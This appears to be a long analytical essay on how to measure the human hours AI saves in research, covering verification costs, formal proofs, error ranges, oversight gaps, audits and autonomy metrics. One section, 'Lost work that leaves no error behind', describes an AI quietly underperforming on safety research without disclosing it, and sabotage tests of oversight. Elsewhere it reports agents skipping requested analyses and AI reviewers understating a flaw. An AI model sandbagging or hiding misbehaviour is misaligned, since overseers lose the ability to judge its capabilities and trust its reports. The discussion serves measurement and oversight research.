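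The same reasoning limits the possible speedup on OpenAI's benchmark. Lijo divides the experts' 404 minutes by the 109 minutes of review and gets a maximum speed ratio of about 3.7, even for an AI that finishes instantly and never fails. Including GPT-5's running time lowers the maximum to 3.56, compared with the factor of 90 suggested by running times alone.

A ceiling on the net gain holds only while verification time stays the same, and reusing earlier checks is one of several ways to reduce that time. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives the example of a hypothetical job that takes 100 units of time, with 20 for producing a design, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for checking. Making production 20 times faster cuts the total to 81. If a later change also leaves three-quarters of the earlier checks valid, and keeping track of them takes 4 units, the total falls to 32.5, which is about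 3.1 times faster than the original. But if the change affects everything, all the checks have to run again, and the record-keeping raises the total from 81 to 85. Reuse saves time only when the checking it avoids would take longer than the record-keeping.

Giving AI larger projects may not improve the speed ratio. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides human effort into specifying the work, breaking it into pieces, verifying it and correcting it, and assumes that each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Under this assumption, a better AI reduces the human hours needed per unit of work, but doubling the size of a project still doubles the human hours. Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is largely built into the assumptions. Automated tests and machine-checked proofs could remove most of the verification hours, though fields differ in how far they can use them,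 and people would still need to specify what they wanted.

Reviewers' capacity also limits the net gain. If two reviewers can each spend 30 hours a week on verification and each AI result takes 5 hours to check, they can check 12 results a week. An AI that produces 20 results a week adds 8 to the backlog weekly, and one that produces 40 adds 28, but the team can't accept more than 12 a week in either case. *Between Spark and Silicon* recommends low-effort early filters to decide which candidates should get more demanding checks, as long as the filters don't replace a check that the team's standard requires.

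### Errors in a small difference

A net saving is the difference between two uncertain numbers, and its error can be large compared with the saving itself. Take the baseline of 100 hours and the 80 charged hours, and suppose each has a standard error of 10%, so 10 hours and 8 hours. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the saving is

√(10² + 8²) ≈ 13 hours

The saving is therefore 20 hours, plus or minus about 13. A 95% range runs from a loss of 5 hours to a saving of 45, and there is about a 6% chance that the project saved no time.

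Large savings are much easier to establish, even without precise timesheets. If the charged hours were 20 instead of 80, the same percentage errors would give a saving of 80 hours, plus or minus 10.

The errors in the baseline and the charged hours may not be independent. If one person estimated both and tends to exaggerate, both will be too high and the errors will partly cancel. For example, if the true hours are 100 and 80 and both estimates are 10% too high, the calculated saving is 22 hours instead of 20. If the person wants the AI to look good, the errors may go in opposite directions. A baseline 10% too high and charged hours 10% too low would turn the same true saving of 20 hours into a reported 38.

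Averaging over many projects reduces only random errors. Over 16 similar projects, the standard error of the average saving would fall from 13 hours to about 3. But if the estimator always sets the baseline 20% too high, for any of the reasons in the previous section, a baseline estimated at 100 hours should be 83, and the saving is 3 hours instead of 20. Adding projects would shrink the standard error without correcting this bias, so the wrong estimate would look more precise.

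Comparing two AI systems on matching projects removes some of the uncertainty, because both savings are measured against the same baseline, whose error cancels. If each system has 80 charged hours, with an error of 8 hours, the difference between their savings still has a standard error of 11 hours. A newer system that really saved 10 hours more could easily appear to save no more than the older one.

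### Reporting the components beside the net figure

A change in one component can be clear even when the total is too noisy to reveal it. In the two-system example, steering fell from 40 hours to 15. With 10% errors, that drop is 25 hours plus or minus about 4, which is far too large to be chance. The rise in verification, 25 hours plus or minus about 6, is nearly as clear. But the difference between the two totals is zero plus or minus 11 hours, so a team that published only its net saving would leave out its best evidence.

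Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a survey of 6,000 office and other digital workers by the Work AI Institute, which Glean, an AI vendor, sponsors. Respondents said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving it context, supervising it and cleaning up its output. The net saving is only about 4.6 hours if the 11 hours are gross, but about 11 if respondents had already subtracted their time with the AI.

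Research teams can avoid that ambiguity by publishing the baseline, the hours counted for each kind of human work and the net saving together, with an error range for each. They should also report the number of attempts and accepted results. The 13 correct solutions from the Aletheia run, for example, show little about labour saved unless readers also know that 200 candidates were judged. Feng and colleagues give both figures and note that the evidence for AI accelerating science often consists only of successes. *From Solvers to Research* similarly recommends that evaluations of AI mathematics cover human interventions, the history of reviews and the resources used.

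Savings in money should be calculated separately from savings in time, because the two can differ even on the same tasks. *The second half of harness design* (2026) argues that a study's cost should include running the AI, human effort, experiments, outside services and rework. On OpenAI's benchmark, trying GPT-5 once made the work 1.12 times as fast and reduced its cost by a factor of 1.18. Trying GPT-4o made the work slower and more expensive, even though running the model cost less than a five-thousandth as much as the expert.

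## What checking costs, and what happens when it is skipped

Verification time limits how much human time an AI can save, and it varies greatly with the kind of result. The right specialist may need only an afternoon to check a machine-checked proof by reading it, while checking a laboratory finding may require a new experiment.

### How the work differs by field

| Kind of result | What a person has to do | What takes the most time | What can still be wrong afterwards |
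|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Read the statement, its definitions and any results it assumes | Definitions written specially for this proof | The statement may not mean what readers think |
| Informal proof | Follow the argument and look up the results it cites | Missing steps and unfamiliar methods | A gap that no reader noticed |
| Research code | Rerun it, and read the tests and the parts that affect the result | Missing settings and records | Cases that the tests don't cover |
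| Data analysis | Trace the data, rerun the analysis and judge whether the design supports the claim | Unfamiliar data and the number of choices made | Correct figures with a wrong conclusion |
| Laboratory finding | Repeat the measurement or the experiment | Materials, equipment and waiting | A misread measurement |

The time needed to check an informal proof, one written in ordinary mathematical language, depends largely on how much the author left out. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of these proofs from a review project in which they took part. They found no confirmed serious error in any main result. But the two assessments of one chapter conflicted, with one recommending minor revisions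 and the other major ones because the argument was too compressed to check fully.

Mistaken objections take up hours too. In another chapter, a reviewer found what looked like a reversed condition. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had omitted the bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The manuscript was correct, but somebody had to check the typeset page to find that out.

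For research code, the records matter as much as the code itself, but most of the research systems Ding and colleagues examined don't publish enough of them for a reviewer to reproduce a run. Even a program that has been proved correct still needs testing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes feeding unusual inputs to a file-compression program that came with a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software the program runs on, which the proof didn't cover.

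Rerunning a data analysis confirms the figures but not the conclusion, and an AI can also fail to do the analysis at all. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers 324 analyses run by AI agents. The researchers made only ten decisions outside the agents' rules, but they had to set aside faulty material from 35 runs. In two runs, the agents replied to a message instead of carrying out the analyses it requested. In two others, an incomplete set of analyses passed the check meant to catch it.

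In laboratory work, a report may lack the experiment that would settle its question. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI scientists in simulated laboratories. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 16 runs on tasks that needed experiments, 12 of them because of how it had planned the experiments. It accepted an explanation without testing the alternative, chose a procedure on weak early evidence, or used up a scarce material before the experiment that should have determined how to use it. Someone could recompute every number in such a report and still miss the problem, and once the material is gone, nobody can run the missing experiment. Completed experiments can also mislead. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds in 2023. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified them.

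### What a proof checker leaves for people to read

Formal proof seems to offer the largest saving in human time, because a small program called a kernel checks every step. Hickey argues that this removes the need for people to review proofs, and no person reviewed the proofs in his project. People need to check only that the proof passed and that its statement is the intended one, so he spent his own time on statements, designs and decisions.

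Formal statements can be hard to read, so Hickey's agents also wrote "certificates", which restate each result in simpler terms. The kernel checks that the original statement implies the simpler one, so the simpler one may be weaker than what the agents proved but can't be stronger.

Hickey's error log supports the idea that mistakes move from proofs to statements and designs. In two weeks of July, the kernel and the agents' checks on each other caught 255 numbered errors, including overly broad claims, outdated citations and badly formed statements. No incorrect proof entered the record, though the kernel guarantees that. A beginner might have missed more faulty statements than Hickey did. Much of the chip also came from code the kernel could not check. Of the 902 storage elements in the design he first submitted, 288 came from machine-checked sources, and AI agents wrote the code for the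 rest.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, think free proof checking makes it harder for human judgement to keep up. They separate three questions: whether the proof is valid, whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, and whether the result matters. A proof checker's kernel answers only the first. When people read proofs line by line, they also noticed statements that made no sense, but they no longer do that reading. OpenAI says AI can now produce certified results for less than $2,000 each in computing. The number of specialists who can judge these results hardly changes, so the number of certified results can grow much faster than the number anyone has understood.

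They also argue that no tool can ever take over answering the second question. A computer can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement. To check it against an informal question, someone must first write the question formally, and then someone must check that version against the informal one. This repeats until a person judges that a formal statement matches what mathematicians had in mind.

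Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of OpenAI's ten August results people still had to read. The formal proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements use 218 definitions written for them instead of the standard versions in mathlib. One result disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Kallel and El Louadi think a qualified reader could get through its 223-line statement in an afternoon, but that a specialist would need days to judge whether it correctly expresses the conjecture. OpenAI's records list the release as reviewed by AI agents.

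Within a day of the release, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted this, and others pointed to an apparent error in the critique. Kallel and El Louadi report that the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later.

Sienicki and Sienicki report that a mathematician named Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, separately constructed a pair of groups that also disproves the conjecture. The conjecture is therefore false even if OpenAI's argument has a flaw. Zhou's work doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family of such groups, and only one of the 18 assessments covers that chapter. Still, a second proof can settle the question most mathematicians care about without anyone interpreting the first proof's 223 lines.

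Kallel and El Louadi are right that a person has to make the final judgement about meaning, but their argument doesn't show that this must always take days. Using mathlib's definitions would help, as they say, and AI can do some of the comparison. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes having one model translate formal statements back into literal mathematical English and another compare the translation with the original. This caught two faulty statements. One lacked a rescaling, and without it a condition would have had no content. The other omitted part of the conclusion. A person who starts from a list of such discrepancies probably needs less time than one who starts without a list.

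Neither side measured how long people take to read a statement and check its meaning, so it is unclear how much of the time saved on proof review is left after that check.

### The unit-distance proof as a test

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than *n*. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

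In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published what they call a "digested, human-verified" version of the AI's proof. The nine mathematicians proved the result in full, simplified and generalised the argument, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. The classic arrangement, a square grid, corresponds to one simple number system. The AI's new step was to use a sequence of increasingly large number systems. The AI had also controlled the behaviour of many different primes in those systems, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime was enough. With specific choices, their version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is barely above 1 but still disproves the conjecture.

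Two groups have since produced formal versions. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents one with 14,831 lines of Lean, and the other has about 33,000. Both assume the same two theorems from earlier work, and the team behind the shorter version checked its statements of those theorems against the sources by hand.

The case supports Hickey on correctness. Anyone who trusts the kernel can skip all 14,831 lines and read only the main statement and the two assumed theorems. The main statement is about points and distances, so it is hard to misunderstand. The Connes statement is much harder to judge because it needs 22 special definitions. The time needed to check a formal result therefore depends more on its statement than on the length of its proof.

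Kallel and El Louadi have the better case on understanding. Mathematicians had to find out that one prime was enough and that much of the method already existed, because a kernel would have accepted the AI's more complicated argument without revealing either fact.

But the May result doesn't show that effortless checking widens the gap between certified and understood results. Kallel and El Louadi contrast its quick acceptance with the Connes dispute, but the two cases differ in more than the use of Lean. The unit-distance problem is famous and easy to state, and in May there was one result to study instead of ten. (Kallel and El Louadi also say the digest had five authors, but it had nine.) The digest appeared on the day of OpenAI's announcement, so its authors must have had the proof beforehand, and the date is little evidence of how long they worked.

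The hours the nine spent establishing that the proof was right count as verification. The hours they spent simplifying and generalising it are new research, and shouldn't be counted as part of the human time behind the AI's result unless the stated standard requires an explanation that people can follow.

Meeting that standard could become time-consuming. In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note.

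### An AI referee for eleven preprints

Most research has no kernel to check it, but AI can still reduce the amount people have to read. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) present OSVerify, which they built at Stanford University. One AI reads a solution, first as a whole and then in smaller pieces, and suggests errors. Another judges whether each suggested error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. They split the task this way because confirming a suggested error should be easier than finding one.

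The aim is to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while losing very few correct ones. If a share *p* of the solutions is correct, and the tool rejects a share *t* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the correct ones, then

solutions read per correct one kept = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *f*))

In the Aletheia run on Erdős problems, 6.5% of the judged solutions were correct, so people had to read an average of 15.4 solutions for each correct one. On a set of research-level problems, OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong solutions while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. A majority vote of AI judges rejected 36% of the wrong solutions under the same limit. If those rates carried over to the Erdős problems, people would read 10.7 solutions per correct one with voting and 7.4 with OSVerify. Nie and colleagues found that, averaged over all their tests, OSVerify left people 46%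 fewer wrong solutions to review than voting did. They used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the AI doing the checking.

They also ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints about major open problems. Liu, who helped build the tool, reports that it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Reports of defects therefore need to include severity, since the defect rate here is 100% if any nontrivial mistake counts and zero if only failed main results do.

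Repeating an ordinary AI review may add little, because AI reviewers can miss the same error. Liu and two coauthors had other AI systems check a draft proof of a conjecture in number theory twelve times, and none of the checks found an error. OSVerify then found one that affected three places.

Liu's notes don't give the time experts needed to confirm the mistakes or the number of false alarms they had to dismiss. The time spent on both belongs in the charged hours. In a related project, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), an AI checker reviewed published papers about AI, and human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged. The other 53, about one in six, took up experts' time without revealing an error. The confirmed mistakes also show that published papers contain errors, so the fair comparison for AI-produced research is the human error rate rather than zero.

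### Human decisions in AI-run economics

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested how much human decisions affect AI-run social science. In the main experiment, AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 200 studies using four datasets, which ranged from modern British health records to Qing-dynasty Chinese population registers.

In half the runs, the agents worked from question to paper without human decisions and wrote their own code for handling the data. In the other half, fixed programs prepared the data and produced the estimates, and a person made three decisions: which question to study, whether the method could support a causal claim, and whether to publish. Three experts judged the results without knowing which system produced them.

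Without the human decisions and fixed programs, 72% of the runs had at least one critical failure, compared with 16% of the runs that included them. These failures included impossible questions, invented references and conclusions that the estimates didn't support. The gap was widest for the Qing registers, the least familiar dataset, where the rate was 88% without the human decisions and fixed programs and 16% with them.

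People weren't responsible for all of the improvement, because the fixed programs changed at the same time. A further 80 runs, 20 for each combination, separated the effect of the people from that of the programs.

| Share of runs with a critical failure | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Human decisions cut the failure rate by 15 percentage points when the programs were fixed and by 25 when they weren't. Each group had only 20 runs, so these differences are 3 and 5 runs, and chance could account for much of either.

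The 16% failure rate also understates how many of the finished papers were faulty, because Zhu and colleagues counted it as a success when a person refused to publish a flawed study. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 runs with human decisions lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures, so people had apparently stopped at least 19. If so, they approved at most 81 studies, and 16 of those, or roughly one in five, were faulty.

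One of the refusals shows what a person contributes to checking a data analysis. The AI proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. A standard test showed that the groups it compared were already diverging before the scheme began. The AI reviewers reported the problem but at first understated it, and the person in charge declined to publish.

Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long the decisions took, so nobody can calculate how much human time each avoided failure required. If the three decisions together took an hour per study, 100 studies would need 100 hours. That is just under 7 hours per avoided failure at a 15-point reduction, and 4 hours at a 25-point reduction. In either case, the decisions would save time overall if a faulty economics paper wastes more than a day of someone else's work.

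### When postponed checking becomes a debt

Researchers can't check everything at once, and they do no harm by leaving an idea unchecked while they explore it. According to *Managing Verification Debt*, verification debt begins when someone uses the unchecked idea to support another claim or decision. The idea may be right, but it still needs to be checked.

In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. About half were unverified at the time, according to Liu. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two were withdrawn because they depended on it.

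Delaying a check leads to more rework on average when more results depend on the unchecked one. Suppose a result takes 6 hours to verify and has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each later result that uses it would take 30 hours to redo. With two later results, delaying the check adds an average of 6 hours of rework (10% of 60), which equals the time needed for the check. With ten, it adds 30 hours (10% of 300).

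*Managing Verification Debt* proposes decision gates to limit this. Before a project moves to its next stage, someone checks the claims that stage depends on, or a named person openly accepts the remaining debt. An account of human time can record the debt on a separate line. In the 40-hour analysis at the start, skipping verification lowered the charged hours from 12 to 8. If the team then relied on the result, the account should show 8 hours charged and 4 hours of verification debt.

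### Telling efficient checking from skipped checking

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that work needs and the oversight it gets. They treat the ability to provide oversight, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools, as a separate quantity.

Suppose a result needs 4 hours of checking, and the staff have 6 hours free but spend only 1. That leaves a gap of 3 hours, which they had time to close. If a better AI reduces the checking needed to 1 hour, the same hour of work leaves no gap, but a timesheet would show 1 hour in both cases.

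To see what difference checking makes, a team has to count the errors that got through. Chan and colleagues propose looking back at defects in AI research work and recording how much human and automated review each had received. They would report the defect rate and the time it took to find defects, separately for minor and serious ones. They rate this as the most demanding of their proposed oversight metrics for companies to carry out.

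One way to do it is as follows:

1. Pick accepted results at random from each level of review, such as full, light and automated only.
2. Have someone recheck them to the full standard without knowing who or what produced them or how much review they had.
3. Confirm each suspected error against the original files, to avoid false alarms like the one caused by the missing bar.
4. Report the number rechecked and the number of minor and serious defects, by level of review.

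Suppose charged hours per result fall from 12 to 8, and the team rechecks 100 results from before the change and 100 from after. If it finds 5 serious defects in each set, the checking has probably become more efficient. If it finds 5 in the first set and 15 in the second, at least some of the saving probably came from skipping checks that were still needed.

If a team rechecks only 30 results and finds no defects, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 10%. Recheckers also miss some defects, and the team can estimate how many by planting known errors. If a rechecker finds 16 of 20 planted errors, then finding 5 real defects in 100 results suggests that there were about 6.

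Comparing defect rates across levels of review can also mislead, because teams usually give the riskiest work the most attention. Fully reviewed results may then contain more defects than lightly reviewed ones, even though the review helped. Teams can avoid this problem by choosing the level of review at random for similar, low-risk results.

At 4 hours each, 100 rechecks add 400 hours, or 0.4 hours for each of 1,000 accepted results. That is little time to spend to find out whether the other savings are real.

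### Auditing what people understand

Rechecking finds errors only after people have accepted the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. Independent auditors would choose an experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method, study it, and question the people who directed the work, much as examiners question a doctoral student. AI assistance would not be allowed.

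The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and how the work was done, and to know the findings well. It wouldn't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. Each important part would need at least one person who understood it. If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work and hold back any release that depended on it until it had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything.

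Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. They found that the projects were producing more code, while human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. The comment rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts.

This fits the view that reviewers are struggling to keep up, but comments per line is a rough measure of attention. AI may write longer code for the same task, which would lower the rate even if people reviewed each change as carefully as before. Reviewers may also read code without commenting, or find fewer problems. Rechecking a sample of the changes for defects would help separate these explanations.

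An audit can't replace verification. A team may understand an experiment well and still have made a mistake in it, or fail to explain a result that is correct. Audits would add to the charged hours wherever acceptance depends on passing one, so a company that introduced them might seem to benefit less from AI. But they would reveal work that was approved without being understood, which looks the same as carefully reviewed work in a count of hours. The prospect of an audit might also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

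### Lost work that leaves no error behind

An AI could hold back safety research by quietly doing less than it can, and neither rechecking nor an audit is likely to reveal what it left undone. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems may try to hide misbehaviour, which could make it hard to tell whether AI is really becoming safer.

Suppose a researcher spends 2 hours supervising a safety task with 20 graded items. The AI could complete 4 of them but stops at 2 without disclosing that it could do more. The timesheet shows 2 hours either way. The time per completed item rises from 30 minutes to an hour, but the researcher would probably conclude that the task was harder than expected. Rechecking the 2 completed items wouldn't reveal that the AI stopped early, because both may be correct.

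According to Bodkin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues also propose instructing an AI to sabotage experiments and seeing whether the company's oversight systems catch it. A team could also give an AI equivalent tasks, some described as safety research and others as ordinary engineering. If the AI consistently completed fewer items under one description, the difficulty of the work couldn't be the reason.

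## Using human hours per result to track autonomy

*Hours per result* is all the charged human hours in a research programme, including those spent on failed attempts, divided by the number of accepted results. Unlike a net saving, it can be calculated without a baseline. If the figure falls from one generation of AI to the next and nothing else has changed, the AI needs less human help. Most of the effort in using the measure this way goes into making sure that nothing else has changed.

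### Building the measure

A laboratory, or an auditor working for a regulator, could build the measure as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of comparable problems and divide it at random into batches, one for each generation of AI.
2. Write down what a result must pass to count as accepted, including who checks it and how thoroughly.
3. Choose a charging rule and keep it. The ledger's wide total is the right one here.
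4. Have people use the AI on every problem in the batch, with the same limits on time and spending, and record all their hours.
5. Divide the total hours by the number of accepted results.
6. Repeat with a new batch when the next generation of AI comes out.

Each generation of AI models needs a fresh batch of problems because models can learn the answers to old ones. METR saw this in July 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR started some agents from a November 2024 record, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", which people had found after that date.

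Dividing the pool at random keeps the batches comparable. First Proof, a series of tests in which AI systems attempt ten research problems with unpublished solutions, changed its problems and scoring between the second and third rounds. *From Solvers to Research* therefore advises against combining the two rounds into one success rate.

Small batches give only a rough estimate of hours per result. Suppose an AI has an even chance of solving each of 20 problems, and people spend 150 hours on the batch. On average it will produce 10 accepted results, at 15 hours each. But luck alone could produce as few as 6 or as many as 14, which would put the figure between 11 and 25 hours. If the AI solves none of the problems, the ratio can't be calculated, and the laboratory should report the hours spent and state that there were no accepted results.

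### Why steering and verification need separate figures

Steering hours measure autonomy, because people steer an AI when it can't work out the next step or takes a wrong one. Verification hours mostly measure trust, because they depend on how much evidence people want before they rely on a result, and that varies with the stakes as well as with the AI. A team developing a drug might spend 40 hours verifying a finding that needed no steering, while another team might spend days steering an AI towards a minor result and accept it after a ten-minute check.

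The laboratory should report setup hours next to steering hours, since longer initial instructions can replace later corrections. Verification hours can also fall because people check less, so the laboratory should recheck a random sample of accepted results, as the previous section described.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory spends 400 human hours on a batch that yields ten accepted results, and a year later spends 150 on another batch that also yields ten. Hours per result fall from 40 to 15. Then two of the later results prove wrong, and people spend 30 hours finding and dealing with the errors.

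| Human hours | First year | Second year | Second year, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Steering | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Review | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Verification | 60 | 50 | 68 |
| Repair | 40 | 10 | 22 |
| **Charged human hours** | **400** | **150** | **180** |
| Accepted results | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| **Hours per result** | **40** | **15** | **22.5** |
| Steering hours per result | 20 | 4 | 5 |
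| Verification hours per result | 6 | 5 | 8.5 |

The general formula for the correction is

corrected hours per result = (charged hours + hours spent on the errors) ÷ (accepted results − results that proved wrong)

Wrong results raise the human hours per result because they both add hours and reduce the number of results to divide them by. Here, they reduce the fall from the first year from 63% to 44%. Steering per result still drops by three-quarters, so the AI did need much less direction. Verification per result rose, so the laboratory had been trusting the second year's results too readily. If people repair the two faulty results and both then pass the original standard, the count returns to ten and the figure is 18 hours, plus the repair time.

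The laboratory should apply the same correction to the first year. If one of those results also proves wrong and takes 15 hours to deal with, the first year's figure becomes 415 ÷ 9, or about 46. Errors take time to surface, so the newest figure will usually look better than it should. The laboratory could remove most of this advantage by republishing each figure after a fixed period, such as a year, and comparing only figures of the same age.

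### What can lower the figure without better AI

Human hours per result can fall sharply when the problems are easier. In the NanoGPT speedrun, most of the early records borrowed existing techniques from elsewhere, and METR estimates that each 1% gain in speed cost about $200 of human labour. From about the nineteenth record onwards, contributors had to invent more themselves, and each 1% gain cost about $2,500. If a laboratory's second batch happened to contain more problems that known methods can solve, its AI would seem far more autonomous even if it had not improved.

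The number of results also depends on how people count them. The 719 manuscripts remaining in OpenAI's October release belong to 372 families. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a family can include the main claim, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Counting manuscripts instead of families would nearly halve the hours per result. Counting one result for each problem in the batch is safer, however many papers that problem produces.

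OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to get those families. If a person spent five minutes on each problem, the total would be 333 hours, or 54 minutes per family. Counting only the problems that made it into the release would cut the time per family to five minutes.

A looser standard of acceptance reduces human hours per result, just as better AI does. In First Proof's third round, thirty experts scored proofs separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on correctness for nine of the ten problems but got full marks for exposition on only four. If checking all ten proofs took 36 hours, that would be 4 hours per correct proof, or 9 hours per proof with full marks for exposition.

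Standards can also slip without anyone changing the rules. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, about 80% of code changes with no sign of AI use got a formal human review in both 2024 and 2026. But reviewers' comments per line on those changes fell to 46% of the earlier rate (36% for changes with signs of AI use). A rule requiring only that a person review each change would have been met just as often, even if the reviews had become much less thorough.

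Users also get better with practice. One NanoGPT contributor told METR their first record took about 70 hours, mostly because they were learning how the contest worked, while their latest took about ten minutes. The contributor called the ten-minute record unrepresentative, and neither of the two people METR interviewed thought finding improvements had become quicker overall, because good ideas were running out. Still, a team on its third generation of AI will probably write better prompts than it did on its first.

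The laboratory can control for several of these problems at once by giving some of the new batch to the old AI, with the same users and the same standard. Suppose the old AI needed 40 human hours per result last year and needs 28 on the new batch, while the new AI needs 15. Then 12 hours of the apparent 25-hour improvement came from easier problems, more practised users or laxer checking, and 13 came from the AI. Users shouldn't know which model they have, if possible, and nobody should work on the same problem with both. This control takes a lot of human time because the old AI needs more steering.

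### When steering nears zero

Once people hardly steer the AI, human hours per result no longer shows how autonomous it is. Suppose each result takes half an hour of steering and eight hours of verification. If a new AI cuts steering fivefold, to six minutes, the total falls only from 8.5 hours to 8.1, and the extra time taken by one unusually careful checker would hide that drop.

Steering time can't show which model is ahead on FrontierMath Erdős, because the benchmark allows no steering. Each model gets one attempt at each of 68 open problems, with at most $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Adamczewski tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

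At this stage, the share of problems that an AI solves without help is a better measure. The problems have to be hard enough that the best AI still fails at many of them, and each new set should include some problems at the previous set's difficulty so that people can compare results across sets. The laboratory should also report the defect rate at a fixed level of checking, because unsupervised work is worth little if much of it is wrong.

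People may still make the important decisions even when they no longer steer individual tasks. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep lists of the actions AI systems may take with and without human approval. They also propose asking researchers how far AI was involved in decisions such as launching a large training run. A company whose AI may start such a run on its own has given it more autonomy than one whose AI needs permission, even if neither company spends any human time on steering.

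Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Both signals are slow and indirect. Chan and colleagues point out that human labour may become more valuable just before full automation, so a company could keep hiring researchers even as AI took over most of the work.

Steering may also fall much faster for some kinds of work than for others. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their evaluations at METR included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A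 laboratory could therefore record almost no steering on proofs or code while its researchers still spent hours deciding what to test. It should batch and report this kind of work separately.

### Interventions, unattended stretches and time horizons

Several other measures of autonomy are easier to collect than hours per result, and each has information that it lacks.

| Measure | What it adds | What it leaves out |
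|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Where the AI went off course, from logs that already exist | The thought behind each intervention, and errors nobody noticed |
| Longest unattended stretch | How long people left the AI alone | Whether the time produced anything, and how fast the AI works |
| Task time horizon | How difficult a task the AI can complete | Work with unclear goals, and the time people spend checking |
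| Money per result | The cost when human time is small | Human hours, and whether anyone understands the result |
| Expenditure horizon | How AI compares with people on the same budget | People and AI working together |

An *intervention* is a human message or action that changes what an AI agent does during a task. Companies can count interventions automatically, and OpenAI already reports them by length of task. But the count gives equal weight to a one-word correction and a redesign that took an afternoon, so four interventions could take four minutes or twelve hours. The rate also falls when nobody is watching the agent. Bodkin and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest thing to a measure of human understanding in the figures AI companies publish, but say it doesn't separate people who understood the AI's code from people who only reacted when something failed.

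The longest unattended stretch is a record, so it tends to grow with the number of attempts. Its length alone is also a poor measure of the work done. In FrontierMath Erdős, 66 of GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts spent their full budget without producing a proof that counted. In six attempts at one of the solved problems, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time but took from 5 to 19 hours. A faster model that solved the same problem in one hour would have a shorter unattended stretch but be no less autonomous. Only stretches that end in an accepted result should count. The silence windows in Hickey's project are more informative than a single record because they cover all the work.

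METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take human experts, doesn't require a laboratory to record its staff's hours. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because people could split them up and do them in parallel. METR reserves long horizons for work whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals another fault. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. An AI with a long horizon may therefore still need human guidance on a real project, where people often have to work out the goal as they go.

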